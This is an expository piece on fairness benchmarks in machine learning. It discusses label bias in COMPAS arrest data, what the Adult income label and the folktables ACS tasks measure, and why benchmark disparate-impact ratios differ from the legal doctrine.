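Label bias makes recorded outcomes misleading, which is a separate problem from selective labels, where some outcomes are missing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest, as when researchers use arrests as a proxy for offences.

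Some researchers try to avoid label bias by testing risk scores only on arrests for violent offences, since police have less discretion over those arrests. The 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues checked whether such arrests are a fair measure, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

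| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of this gap comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but the gap was 15 percentage points when the two areas were combined.

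The study offers two main explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, who mostly have Black victims. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black people, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how police departments record incidents could also contribute. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each offence, the relationship between race and arrest was weak, and its direction sometimes varied with the victim's race and the police department. They conclude that no single correction for race would fix the data.

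These results don't transfer directly to COMPAS, because Florida was not one of the 16 states and the data cover only incidents that the police knew about. Still, the results make it hard to assume that arrests always exaggerate offending by Black people. The COMPAS label combines drug offences, assaults and many other offences, so the overall direction of its bias is unknown.

### How a worse model can score higher

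Label bias can give the wrong model the higher accuracy. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 defendants who look the same on every other feature, and 70 in each reoffend. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 63 of its 70 reoffenders, but they arrest only 42 of the 70 in the second.

A model without the neighbourhood as an input predicts a new arrest for everyone, because 105 of the 200 people were arrested again. If the neighbourhood is added, the model predicts a new arrest for everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second.

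| | Without neighbourhood | With neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about arrest | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 121 of 200 (60.5%) |
| Correct about reoffending | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The second model's measured accuracy is eight points higher, but the model is 20 points less accurate at predicting who reoffends. Its gain in measured accuracy comes entirely from predicting where the police make arrests. If 80 per cent of the Black defendants and 20 per cent of the white ones lived in the first neighbourhood, the model would also have a demographic parity gap of 60 points, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

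The example uses high rates so that knowing the neighbourhood moves some predictions across the threshold. For people with a low risk of arrest in both neighbourhoods, the two models would make the same predictions.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result for predictions judged by their average squared error. Adding a feature makes predictions of offending worse if, among otherwise similar people, the feature is correlated with arrest but is either correlated with offending in the opposite direction or not correlated with it at all. The proof assumes that the feature has a linear effect on the prediction.

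Arrest records can make the person who is less likely to reoffend look like the higher risk. If two people have three earlier arrests each, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there lead to arrest more often. That person is more likely to be arrested again but may be less likely to reoffend. The usual COMPAS features don't include neighbourhood, but the number of earlier offences comes from the same policing as the label. A model can therefore gain accuracy partly because the same people keep attracting police attention.

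### What arrest data can still support

Arrests still carry information about offending. In surveys, the racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. This suggests that violent offenders in the two racial groups are about equally likely to be arrested on average, although Fogliato and colleagues found that the chances vary by place and offence.

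A label can also miss many offences without changing how a model ranks people by risk. If police caught half of all reoffenders, with the same chance of catching each one, a 20 per cent chance of arrest would mean a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, and a 30 per cent chance would mean 60 per cent. The model's probabilities would be too low, and a threshold of one half would be in the wrong place, but the ranking would be right. Missed offences can distort the ranking when some reoffenders are more likely to be caught than others.

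Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large those differences would have to be to overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) do this for COMPAS by assuming that some white defendants with a negative label were "hidden recidivists", who reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assume that the labels of Black defendants are correct and that nobody was arrested by mistake.

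In ProPublica's counts, the two groups' reoffending rates would be equal if there were 295 hidden reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants. Nobody knows what scores those 295 people would have, so the table shows the two extremes.

| | White, as recorded | White, if all 295 had low scores | White, if all 295 had higher scores | Black, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 29.3% | 4.5% | 44.8% |
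| False negative rate | 47.7% | 60.0% | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.1% | 59.1% | 93.7% | 63.0% |

Both error-rate gaps remain at either extreme. The impossibility theorems do not imply that the gaps come only from unequal base rates. Equal base rates would make equal error rates possible, but under these assumptions this score would still have unequal error rates at this threshold.

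Label bias could more easily undermine Northpointe's defence. The positive predictive value for white defendants could be anywhere from slightly below the figure for Black defendants to far above it. Calibration could fail with much less label bias. If 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended undetected, a standard statistical test would no longer find the score calibrated by race. The result would be the same with 30 undetected reoffenders spread over scores 6 to 8.

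Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. In data from Pennsylvania, the researchers' own risk model seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The discrepancy could disappear if about 7 per cent of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

Sensitivity analysis cannot determine how many reoffenders go undetected, and its extreme cases are unlikely. Narrowing the range requires outside evidence, such as surveys in which people report their own offending. Most of those surveys cover young people in a few places, so applying them to adults in Broward County would need further assumptions.

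### From a score to a decision

Even a perfect label would not show how a court treats people, because judges can usually overrule a risk score. Bao and colleagues describe many points where people's choices affect what happens. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, while most places leave the decision to a judge. Some studies suggest that judges depart from recommendations more often for Black defendants, though the effect on racial gaps in detention is unclear.

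Local officials also decide what a score means. The predicted chance of rearrest for people labelled "high-risk" ranges from 10 to 42 per cent across risk tools. The guidelines for one widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, advise against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, used it to recommend detaining people with the highest scores. Replacing a model with one that has smaller gaps between groups could therefore change little in court, or make detention less equal.

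The label is also a poor match for the decision a pretrial judge makes. US courts have accepted few reasons for holding someone before trial other than the risk of flight and the danger of violent crime, but the COMPAS label counts many non-violent offences. The two-year window can also extend past the end of the defendant's case, when the judge's original decision no longer applies and a new arrest would lead to a new assessment.

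Because of these problems, Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic benchmark. Researchers can learn little about courts by comparing fairness methods on it, and readers may mistake the results for evidence about courts. Bao and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon criminal justice data, but they recommend that those who want to study courts work with specialists who know how officials collected the data. They also recommend describing how the model would be used and what could go wrong.

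Researchers who only need to test an algorithm can use a simulation that contains both the true outcome and a biased record of it. They can then check whether a method that improves results on the biased record also improves them on the true outcome, which is impossible on COMPAS. The result depends on how the researchers assume policing works, so a simulation can show that a method fails under some kind of bias but not how common that bias is in Broward County. Bao and colleagues also recommend documenting each dataset's history and testing whether fairness methods still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong.

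Some researchers still use the file without correcting it. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduce correlation tuning, one of the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison. They test it on five datasets that they say "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". Their COMPAS data have 7,214 people, 54.9 per cent of them without a new arrest, which matches the uncorrected file. Correlation tuning changes the recorded group of some training examples to weaken the link between group and label. The number it changes depends on how many people in each group have a positive label, and ProPublica's mistake distorted those counts.

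Data problems can also arise after the data is downloaded. The same paper reports an accuracy of about 81 per cent for boosted trees on COMPAS and 67 per cent on a dataset of credit card customers. Its logistic regressions reach 68 per cent on COMPAS and 81 per cent on the credit card data, so the boosted trees' results for the two datasets are probably swapped.

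## What the Adult label measures and what newer census data show

The Adult label comes from a person's answer to a household survey about income, whereas a positive COMPAS label at least records something officials did to a defendant. No employer or bank used that survey answer to decide whether to hire the person or give them a loan.

### An answer to a survey question

The survey behind Adult asks for total income before tax in the previous calendar year, according to the *INCTOT* page from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that republishes census data in a consistent format. People who answered in 1994 therefore reported their 1993 income. The total includes wages, business profits, interest, rent, pensions, child support and welfare payments, so the label probably measures more than what an employer paid.

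Income is one of the hardest facts to collect by asking people, as Citro (2024) notes. Some people misreport it and others don't answer. When someone doesn't report their earnings, the Census Bureau fills in the amount that a similar person reported. About 20 per cent of earnings answers were missing by the time Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues studied the problem in *Trouble in the Tails?* (2015). The share in 1994 was probably lower, because refusals rose sharply during the 1990s and early 2000s. Adult has no column showing which incomes the Bureau filled in.

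Filled-in incomes can hide real differences between groups, because the "similar" person is matched on only some characteristics. Bollinger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that, among men who reported their earnings, trade union members earned about 21 per cent more than other men. Among men whose earnings the Bureau had filled in, the difference was only about 2 per cent, because union membership was not used in the matching. Neither was whether people were born abroad, and native country is one of Adult's features. Sex is always used in the matching, so filled-in incomes should better preserve differences between men and women.

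A false negative on Adult is only a wrong guess about someone's income. A high-earning woman whom the model labels a low earner loses nothing, and a real lender could ask to see her payslips. Papers on fairness nevertheless often describe the label as if it were a decision. Li and colleagues, for example, list income prediction among "fairness-critical decision domains". A gap in predictions between men and women also doesn't show that the model caused it, since high incomes in the file are already 19.5 percentage points more common among men. Discrimination by employers may explain part of that difference, but the gap in predictions can't show how much.

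### Tracing and rebuilding the file

Ding and colleagues traced Adult to the Current Population Survey using the documentation of a closely related dataset that Kohavi also helped create. The survey's 1994 supplement had more than 400 columns that could correspond to Adult's 15 columns (14 attributes and the label).

For each of those 15 columns, the team searched for census columns with a similar meaning and translated the census codes into Adult's. They accepted a column only if every row in Adult still had an exact match in the census data on that column and all those already accepted. This worked for 13 of the 15 and very nearly for native country. They could not match the last column, "fnlwgt", a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the population. It describes the survey design more than the person.

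The rebuilt file has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, probably because Becker used the weight to exclude some people and the team could not. Its main advantage is that it gives each person's income in dollars, so researchers can choose any cut-off.

### Moving the cut-off

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. Adult's $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile overall, and at a higher percentile among women and Black people. To test how much the cut-off matters, Ding and colleagues relabelled the rebuilt file at values from $6,000 to $70,000. They trained boosted trees at each cut-off, then applied three interventions: the 2013 re-encoding method, exponentiated gradient reduction and group-specific thresholds.

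Accuracy and the gaps between men and women changed substantially with the income cut-off. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. When exponentiated gradient reduction enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, so few people had a positive label that the confidence intervals for this gap became too wide to compare methods usefully.

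A small example shows how the same incomes can produce such different results. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women:

| Income | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $26,000 | 38 | 62 |
| $26,001 to $50,000 | 32 | 27 |
| Above $50,000 | 30 | 11 |

Now compare a model that knows only each person's sex with a perfect model.

| | Cut-off at $26,000 | Cut-off at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor's accuracy | 50% | 79.5% |
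| Most accurate rule using only sex | High for men, low for women | Low for everyone |
| That rule's accuracy | 62% | 79.5% |
| That rule's demographic parity gap | 100 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy it loses by closing the gap | 12 points | 0 points |
| Perfect model's demographic parity gap | 24 points | 19 points |
| Accuracy it loses by closing the gap | 12 points | 9.5 points |

With a cut-off of $26,000, a rule that uses only sex gives all men one prediction and all women the other. Making it treat them alike would remove all the accuracy it gains from using sex. At $50,000, most men and most women are below the cut-off, so the rule ignores sex and predicts a low income for everyone. Its predictions then show no gap between men and women, although the underlying incomes are just as unequal. Real models use more features and fall between these extremes.

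For the perfect model, raising the cut-off shrinks the gap but worsens the disparate impact ratio, from 0.61 (38/62) to 0.37 (11/30).

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, found a similar pattern when they moved the income cut-off in steps of ten percentiles. Gaps between groups were largest when the cut-off was near the middle of the income distribution and smaller when it was below the 30th percentile or above the 70th, where Adult's usual cut-off falls. They advise practitioners to avoid splitting incomes at the median because it tends to maximise disparities. This is questionable advice for a fairness test, since a researcher could make a method look fairer by moving the cut-off, without any change in people's incomes.

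### Five replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau requires about 3.5 million households to answer each year. Their software package, folktables, downloads a public sample of the responses and turns it into five prediction tasks. The table gives their results for the whole country in 2018.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Constant predictor (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Boosted trees (%) |
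|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000, among people over 16 who work | 1,664,500 | 63.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 78.5 |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year earlier, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| ACSEmployment | Employment, among people aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 78.5 |
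| ACSTravelTime | A commute of more than 20 minutes, among workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3 | 57.4 | 65.0 |

A model with 79.7 per cent accuracy on ACSIncome has learned more than one with 87 per cent on Adult. It beats the constant predictor by 16.6 points, compared with about 11 for the best models on Adult. The constant predictor does worse on ACSIncome because earning more than $50,000 had become more common by 2018, when 36.9 per cent of people in the task did so.

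Differences in accuracy between learners are also easier to detect on these tasks. With a fifth of ACSIncome held back for testing, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy is about 0.14 percentage points either way, compared with 2 points on COMPAS. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 2 to 7.6 points, depending on the task.

Some of that lead may come from how the team prepared the data. They appear to have treated codes for categories such as occupation as ordinary quantities, since they put every feature on a common numerical scale. A tree can split such codes into many ranges, but logistic regression can only fit a probability of a positive label that rises or falls steadily with the code number. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also enters ACS codes directly and acknowledges this as a limitation.

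### Differences between states and years

The package provides 255 versions of each task, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues used them to test whether a fairness result from one place holds elsewhere. On ACSIncome, the re-encoding method cut the gap in positive predictions between white and Black people by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Group-specific thresholds reduced accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

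Results were also unpredictable when the team trained a model in one state and tested it in another. Accuracy and the racial gap could each go up or down, and a model adjusted to have no gap in the training state could have one elsewhere. Thresholds that equalise two groups' rates in California may not do so in Texas, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently there. For example, if Black workers in the new state are less often in well-paid occupations, a smaller share of them will score above the old threshold.

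More recently, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) found the same problem in models trained on data from 80,000 Californians and tested in 11 other states. With two standard fairness methods, one applied during training and one afterwards, the gap in error rates exceeded the target in every state. The paper's own method came closest to the target.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state.

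| | National: accuracy (%) | National: gap (points) | By state: accuracy (%) | By state: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7 | 17.7 | 82.8 | 16.9 |
| Re-encoding | 78.7 | 16.6 | 79.4 | 14.0 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2 | 0.3 | 80.2 | −0.6 |

Intervening state by state gives higher accuracy, but separate state models are about one point more accurate even without an intervention, and the thresholds lower accuracy by about 2.5 points either way. The advantage probably comes from information about where people live, which is not among the features in ACSIncome. These gaps also combine all the states, so a national gap near zero can hide gaps in opposite directions in different states.

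Results were steadier over time. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year through 2018, but its racial gap barely changed, with or without a fairness intervention. However, those four years are a short test and did not include a recession.

A comparison over a longer period, between the rebuilt Adult file and ACSIncome, is harder to interpret. On the 1994 data, boosted trees correctly identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. On the 2018 data, they identified 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset from a later period does not necessarily reduce disparities. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that disparities grew, because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 while incomes rose. It therefore fell from the 76th percentile of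 income to about the 63rd, and the team's experiment shows that gaps depend on the cut-off.

### Choices that the new data leave open

Researchers have used the new tasks widely, though not always in ways that keep their advantages. ACSIncome still uses a $50,000 cut-off by default so that it can replace Adult, so the cut-off is as arbitrary as before unless a researcher changes it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi moved it to the median, $38,000. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* describes a version that supplies exact incomes and lets users choose the cut-off.

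Using exact incomes also carries a risk, because they can be attached to the wrong people. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports that this happened when the researchers looked up incomes by row number after folktables had filtered and renumbered the rows. The software gave no error message. The researchers noticed only because income had almost no correlation with education or hours worked, and they fixed the problem before running their experiments.

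The size of the new data also helps only if researchers use it. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that calls the ACS data the improved version of Adult, includes 16,249 people from the ACS and 45,222 from Adult. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses ACSIncome data for only 22,268 people, all from Alabama. The researchers chose Alabama partly because it has some of the largest gaps. This gives fairness methods large gaps to reduce, but the results are a poor guide to the typical state.

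Even the full survey is less precise for small groups. In simulations of a 1 per cent sample of Nebraska, *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) found larger errors for Native American, Black and Asian people than for white people.

Researchers also have to decide whether to use the survey's weights. Each ACS record has a weight that estimates how many people in the population it represents. Suppose a model makes false positives for 10 per cent of 100 city residents and 30 per cent of 100 rural residents. The unweighted rate is 20 per cent. If each city record represents 90 people and each rural record 30, the weighted rate is 15 per cent.

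Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that survey weights can reverse a conclusion about fairness. They predicted employment in 29 states over ten survey years and tested whether regularly updating a model, rather than training it only once, changed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people. Updating narrowed the gap by 0.69 points on average when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when the survey weights were applied to the same predictions.

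Updating worsened the false positive rate for Black people by 0.56 points without weights and 1.06 points with them, which neither average shows on its own. Ceross and Zhu note that their figures describe the records they kept, not the whole country. The same caution applies to any unweighted result, including those in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, which states that its findings describe only its sample of 207,019 Californians.

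Much of this variety is useful for testing methods under changing conditions. *ShapShift* (2026) pairs the 255 versions of each task to simulate moving a model from one state or year to another, which gives 32,385 possible pairs. Adult cannot provide such pairs because it has only one sample from one year.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still calls Adult arguably the most studied benchmark. To get a label with three classes, the researchers divided the lower earners into those with at most a high-school education and those with more. Adult already has an education column, so a model that keeps it as a feature can separate those two classes perfectly once it knows that someone is a lower earner.

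### Income is still not a decision

The ACS tasks are a clear improvement for comparing algorithms because they are newer and much larger, their origin is well documented, and researchers can change the cut-off. But they cover only the United States, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

The income label is still a survey answer. The Census Bureau asks ACS respondents for their "best estimate" of income over the past 12 months, according to the World Bank's *2015 American Community Survey* (2025), a catalogue entry for the data. The Bureau surveys people throughout the year, so IPUMS warns that the amounts are not in the dollars of a single calendar year. Answers given in January 2018 and December 2018 cover almost entirely different periods. Bollinger and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of earnings answers were missing in the ACS too.

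Even a better measure of income would not record a decision. ACSIncome records what people received from all sources over the past year, not what an employer offered them. Its features include marital status and position in the household, which an employer would have little legitimate reason to consider when setting pay. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) nevertheless proposes that employers could use ACSIncome to predict a new hire's salary, and that city planners could use ACSTravelTime to route traffic.

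The other tasks have similar problems. It is unclear whether a predicted long commute is good or bad for the person, so a gap between groups has no obvious meaning. ACSEmployment includes people up to age 90, and many of those without a job are retired or studying rather than turned down by an employer.

Ding and colleagues intend the tasks for comparing methods and fairness criteria. They do not present them as models of real decisions, and they warn against using them alone to investigate inequality.

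ACSPublicCoverage comes closest to recording a decision, because a public agency has to enrol people in programmes such as Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. But the survey records only whether someone is covered, so a person who never applied has the same label as someone the agency rejected.

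## Why a gap on a benchmark is not disparate impact in law

Papers that test fairness methods on COMPAS and Adult often report a "disparate impact ratio". Disparate impact is a term from US law for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The ratio measures only the size of a difference between groups.

### The steps of a claim

The doctrine of disparate impact began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. The rules applied to everyone, but the Court cited census figures showing that 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.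 The Court held that, even if the company had not meant to exclude anyone, the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination.

Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include the doctrine, a history that a law firm summarises in Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims about age discrimination at work in 2005 and about housing in 2015. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, describe how courts divide the work of proving such a claim:

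1. The person suing identifies a specific practice, such as a test or a scoring model, and shows that it produces a disparity among the people subject to it.
2. The employer, lender or landlord shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, another practice with a smaller disparity, would serve the same purpose.

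Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms, and 80 per cent of male applicants pass the test but only 30 per cent of female applicants do. A rejected applicant could base a disparate impact claim on that 50-point gap, but the warehouse can defend the test by showing that its packers need that strength. The applicant could still win by showing that a test at 25 kilograms selects equally good packers and passes more women.

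### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for disparities. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule helps an agency decide which cases to investigate. An employer can still justify a practice with a ratio of 0.7 or lose a case over one with a ratio of 0.9.

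The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold because a ratio does not reflect the number of people assessed. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If a test passes 90 per cent of 10,000 men and 80 per cent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.89, well above 0.8, although the difference is about 20 times its standard error and 1,000 more women than men fail.

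*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) turned the guideline into a mathematical definition, under which a dataset has disparate impact if its disparate impact ratio is 0.8 or less, with "yes" as the favourable outcome.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" connects the ratio of the two groups' selection rates to how well the data reveal group membership. Suppose a model selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and the ratio is 0.8, so it selects a share 1.25β of the other group. Someone who guesses that everyone selected belongs to the other group and everyone rejected belongs to the disadvantaged group is wrong about a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − 1.25β of the other, an average error of ½ − β/8. For the same β, a lower ratio makes the guess more accurate. Therefore, if nobody can guess the group from the features with an average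 error of ½ − β/8 or less, no model using only those features can select a share β of the disadvantaged group and have a ratio of 0.8 or lower.

The mathematical definition of disparate impact is useful, but it requires only a table with a group column and a yes-or-no column. It leaves out the business purpose and the alternatives. The "yes" does not have to be anyone's decision, so researchers can calculate a disparate impact ratio for a label.

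### The ratio on both files

The table gives ratios for Northpointe's score, the labels, and two logistic regressions that Barach trained. The percentages for the regressions are calculated from their published gaps and ratios.

| What counts as favourable | Disadvantaged group (%) | Other group (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: low Northpointe score, Black and white defendants | 41.2 | 65.2 | 0.63 |
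| COMPAS: no new arrest, 7,214-person file | 48.6 | 60.6 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS: no new arrest, 5,278-person file | 47.7 | 60.9 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS: logistic regression predicts no new arrest | 49 | 77 | 0.65 |
| Adult: high income, women and men | 10.9 | 30.4 | 0.36 |
| Adult: high income, non-white and white people | 15.3 | 25.4 | 0.60 |
| Adult: logistic regression predicts high income, women and men | 1.4 | 18.4 | 0.08 |

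In the Adult data, the share of women with high incomes is 0.36 times the share of men. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce that ratio, which is far below the guideline's 0.8. To reach 0.8 without changing any predictions for men, the model would have to predict high incomes for 24.3 per cent of women, and more than half of those predictions would be wrong. On COMPAS, a perfectly accurate model would narrowly pass on the larger file and narrowly fail on the smaller one, so the result would depend on which rows a researcher had deleted.

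The ratio for Northpointe's score also depends on whether medium scores count as favourable. Among defendants with no new arrest, the ratio of favourable scores is 0.72 if only low scores count and 0.88 if medium scores count too. A court would need to know how officials treated people with medium scores to decide which ratio mattered.

Barach's paper on auditing automated hiring presents dataset labels as decisions. It treats an income above $50,000 as "the advance decision", meaning that an employer moves an applicant to the next stage, and reports "severe real disparate impact". It describes a woman in the Adult test data, who had only answered a government survey, as a qualified candidate whom the hiring system rejected. On COMPAS, the paper describes the favourable outcome as a low-risk assessment, but its base rates are the shares of people with no new arrest.

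Barach's model also takes sex, race and age group as inputs. An employer who scored applicants that way would probably face a claim of disparate treatment, which concerns decisions that depend directly on a protected characteristic, so disparate impact might not be the main issue. Barach warns that the numbers are not a legal finding about any particular system. The ratio of 0.08 is not evidence about hiring, though the method could be useful to someone with access to a real hiring model.

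### What the files lack

Neither file contains enough for a legal claim, though COMPAS comes closer.

| A claim needs | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker | Judges, but the file does not show how the score affected their decisions | None |
| People subject to the practice | Defendants whom the county scored | Survey respondents, who had not applied for anything |
| A specific practice | Northpointe's score, but not a model that a researcher trained later | None |
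| A justification to examine | No record of why a judge relied on a score | None |

The missing pool of applicants matters because a practice can affect applicants very differently from the whole population. Suppose an engineering firm hires 10 of 100 female applicants and 40 of 400 male applicants. It hires 10% of each group, so the ratio of the selection rates is 1, although far fewer women than men in the general population might have met its requirements. The firm's advertising could still discourage women from applying, but that would be a different practice and would need its own evidence.

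Census data can sometimes help prove a disparate impact claim, as they did in Griggs. If a landlord accepted only tenants with incomes above $50,000, a survey could show how many men and women the requirement excluded. The landlord would then have to justify it. A tenant's lawyer would want recent figures for people looking for homes in that area, which Adult does not contain.

### The law for a court's risk score

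Title VII covers employment, so it would not govern a county's use of COMPAS on defendants awaiting trial. The laws on credit and housing do not apply either. The main federal limits are the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause and, if the county receives federal money, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin.

The Equal Protection Clause and Title VI both require proof of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a racially disproportionate effect does not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause, and it confirmed in 2001 that Title VI has the same limit. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also forbade recipients of federal money to use methods that had a discriminatory effect. The 2001 ruling prevented private individuals from suing under those regulations, which left enforcement to the government. The Department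 of Justice (2025) then removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its own regulations on 10 December 2025.

A ratio of 0.63 would therefore not be enough for a Broward County defendant to win a federal discrimination claim, even if the score had determined who stayed in jail. The defendant would need evidence that officials adopted or used the score in order to disadvantage Black people. Showing that another score was equally accurate and had a smaller gap would not prove that intent.

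### What equal accuracy adds to a claim

Accuracy matters most at the last step of a disparate impact claim. If two models predict equally well, the one with the smaller gap may be a less discriminatory alternative. Similarly accurate models can treat groups differently, so a plaintiff has reason to suspect that such an alternative exists, and a company has reason to look for one before it is sued.

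Equal accuracy does not prove that two models serve a lender's purpose equally well. Suppose a lender compares two models on 1,000 applicants. Model A wrongly approves 50 people and wrongly rejects 100, while model B wrongly approves 100 and wrongly rejects 50. Both are 85 per cent accurate. If a default costs $5,000 and a missed good loan costs $500, model A's mistakes cost $300,000 and model B's cost $525,000. The lender could reasonably argue that model B serves its purpose less well, regardless of the size of model B's fairness gap.

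The courts have not settled how much extra cost a company must accept to use a less discriminatory model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the federal housing department said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule one out. They also quote a common complaint from the lending industry that nobody has said how long a company must search for a better model, given that another round of training might always find one.

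### Deciding when to stop searching

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop training new models. A company first fixes a training procedure that includes some randomness, such as a random division of the data, and decides how accurate a model must be to meet its needs. It trains one model at a time, discards any that are not accurate enough, and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. It stops when the expected benefit of training another model is less than the cost.

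The expected benefit is the product of two quantities:

expected reduction in the gap = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is better

The company knows neither quantity, so the rule uses an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap so far, because a gap cannot fall below zero. For the chance of improvement after training t models, where t is at least 2, Hays and colleagues prove this limit:

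chance ≤ 1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the risk that the limit fails at any point in the search. With α at 5 per cent and a best gap of 8 points, the limits are:

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next is better (%) | Highest expected reduction in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

If the gap stayed at 8 points, a company that required an expected reduction of at least one point to justify another model would stop after 54 models. A company with a threshold of a tenth of a point would stop after about 770.

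These limits are cautious. Before a search begins, the chance that the 61st model will beat the first 60 is 1 in 61, or 1.6 per cent. The limit of 11.3 per cent is higher because it allows for an unlucky run of models and holds at every stage, so the company can look at its results and decide whether to continue. If the company can justify assuming that very small gaps are rarer than slightly larger ones, it can halve the limit on the improvement and stop sooner.

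### Results on Adult, employment and mortgage data

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on Adult, on the folktables employment task for Alabama in 2018, and on New York mortgage applications from 2017. Only the mortgage data record a lender's decisions, although they call Adult "a lending prediction task". For each dataset, they drew a sample of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on different random parts of it, then repeated this with 45 samples. They used the full dataset to calculate each model's true gap between white and non-white people. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

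| Learner | Adult | Employment, Alabama | Mortgages, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

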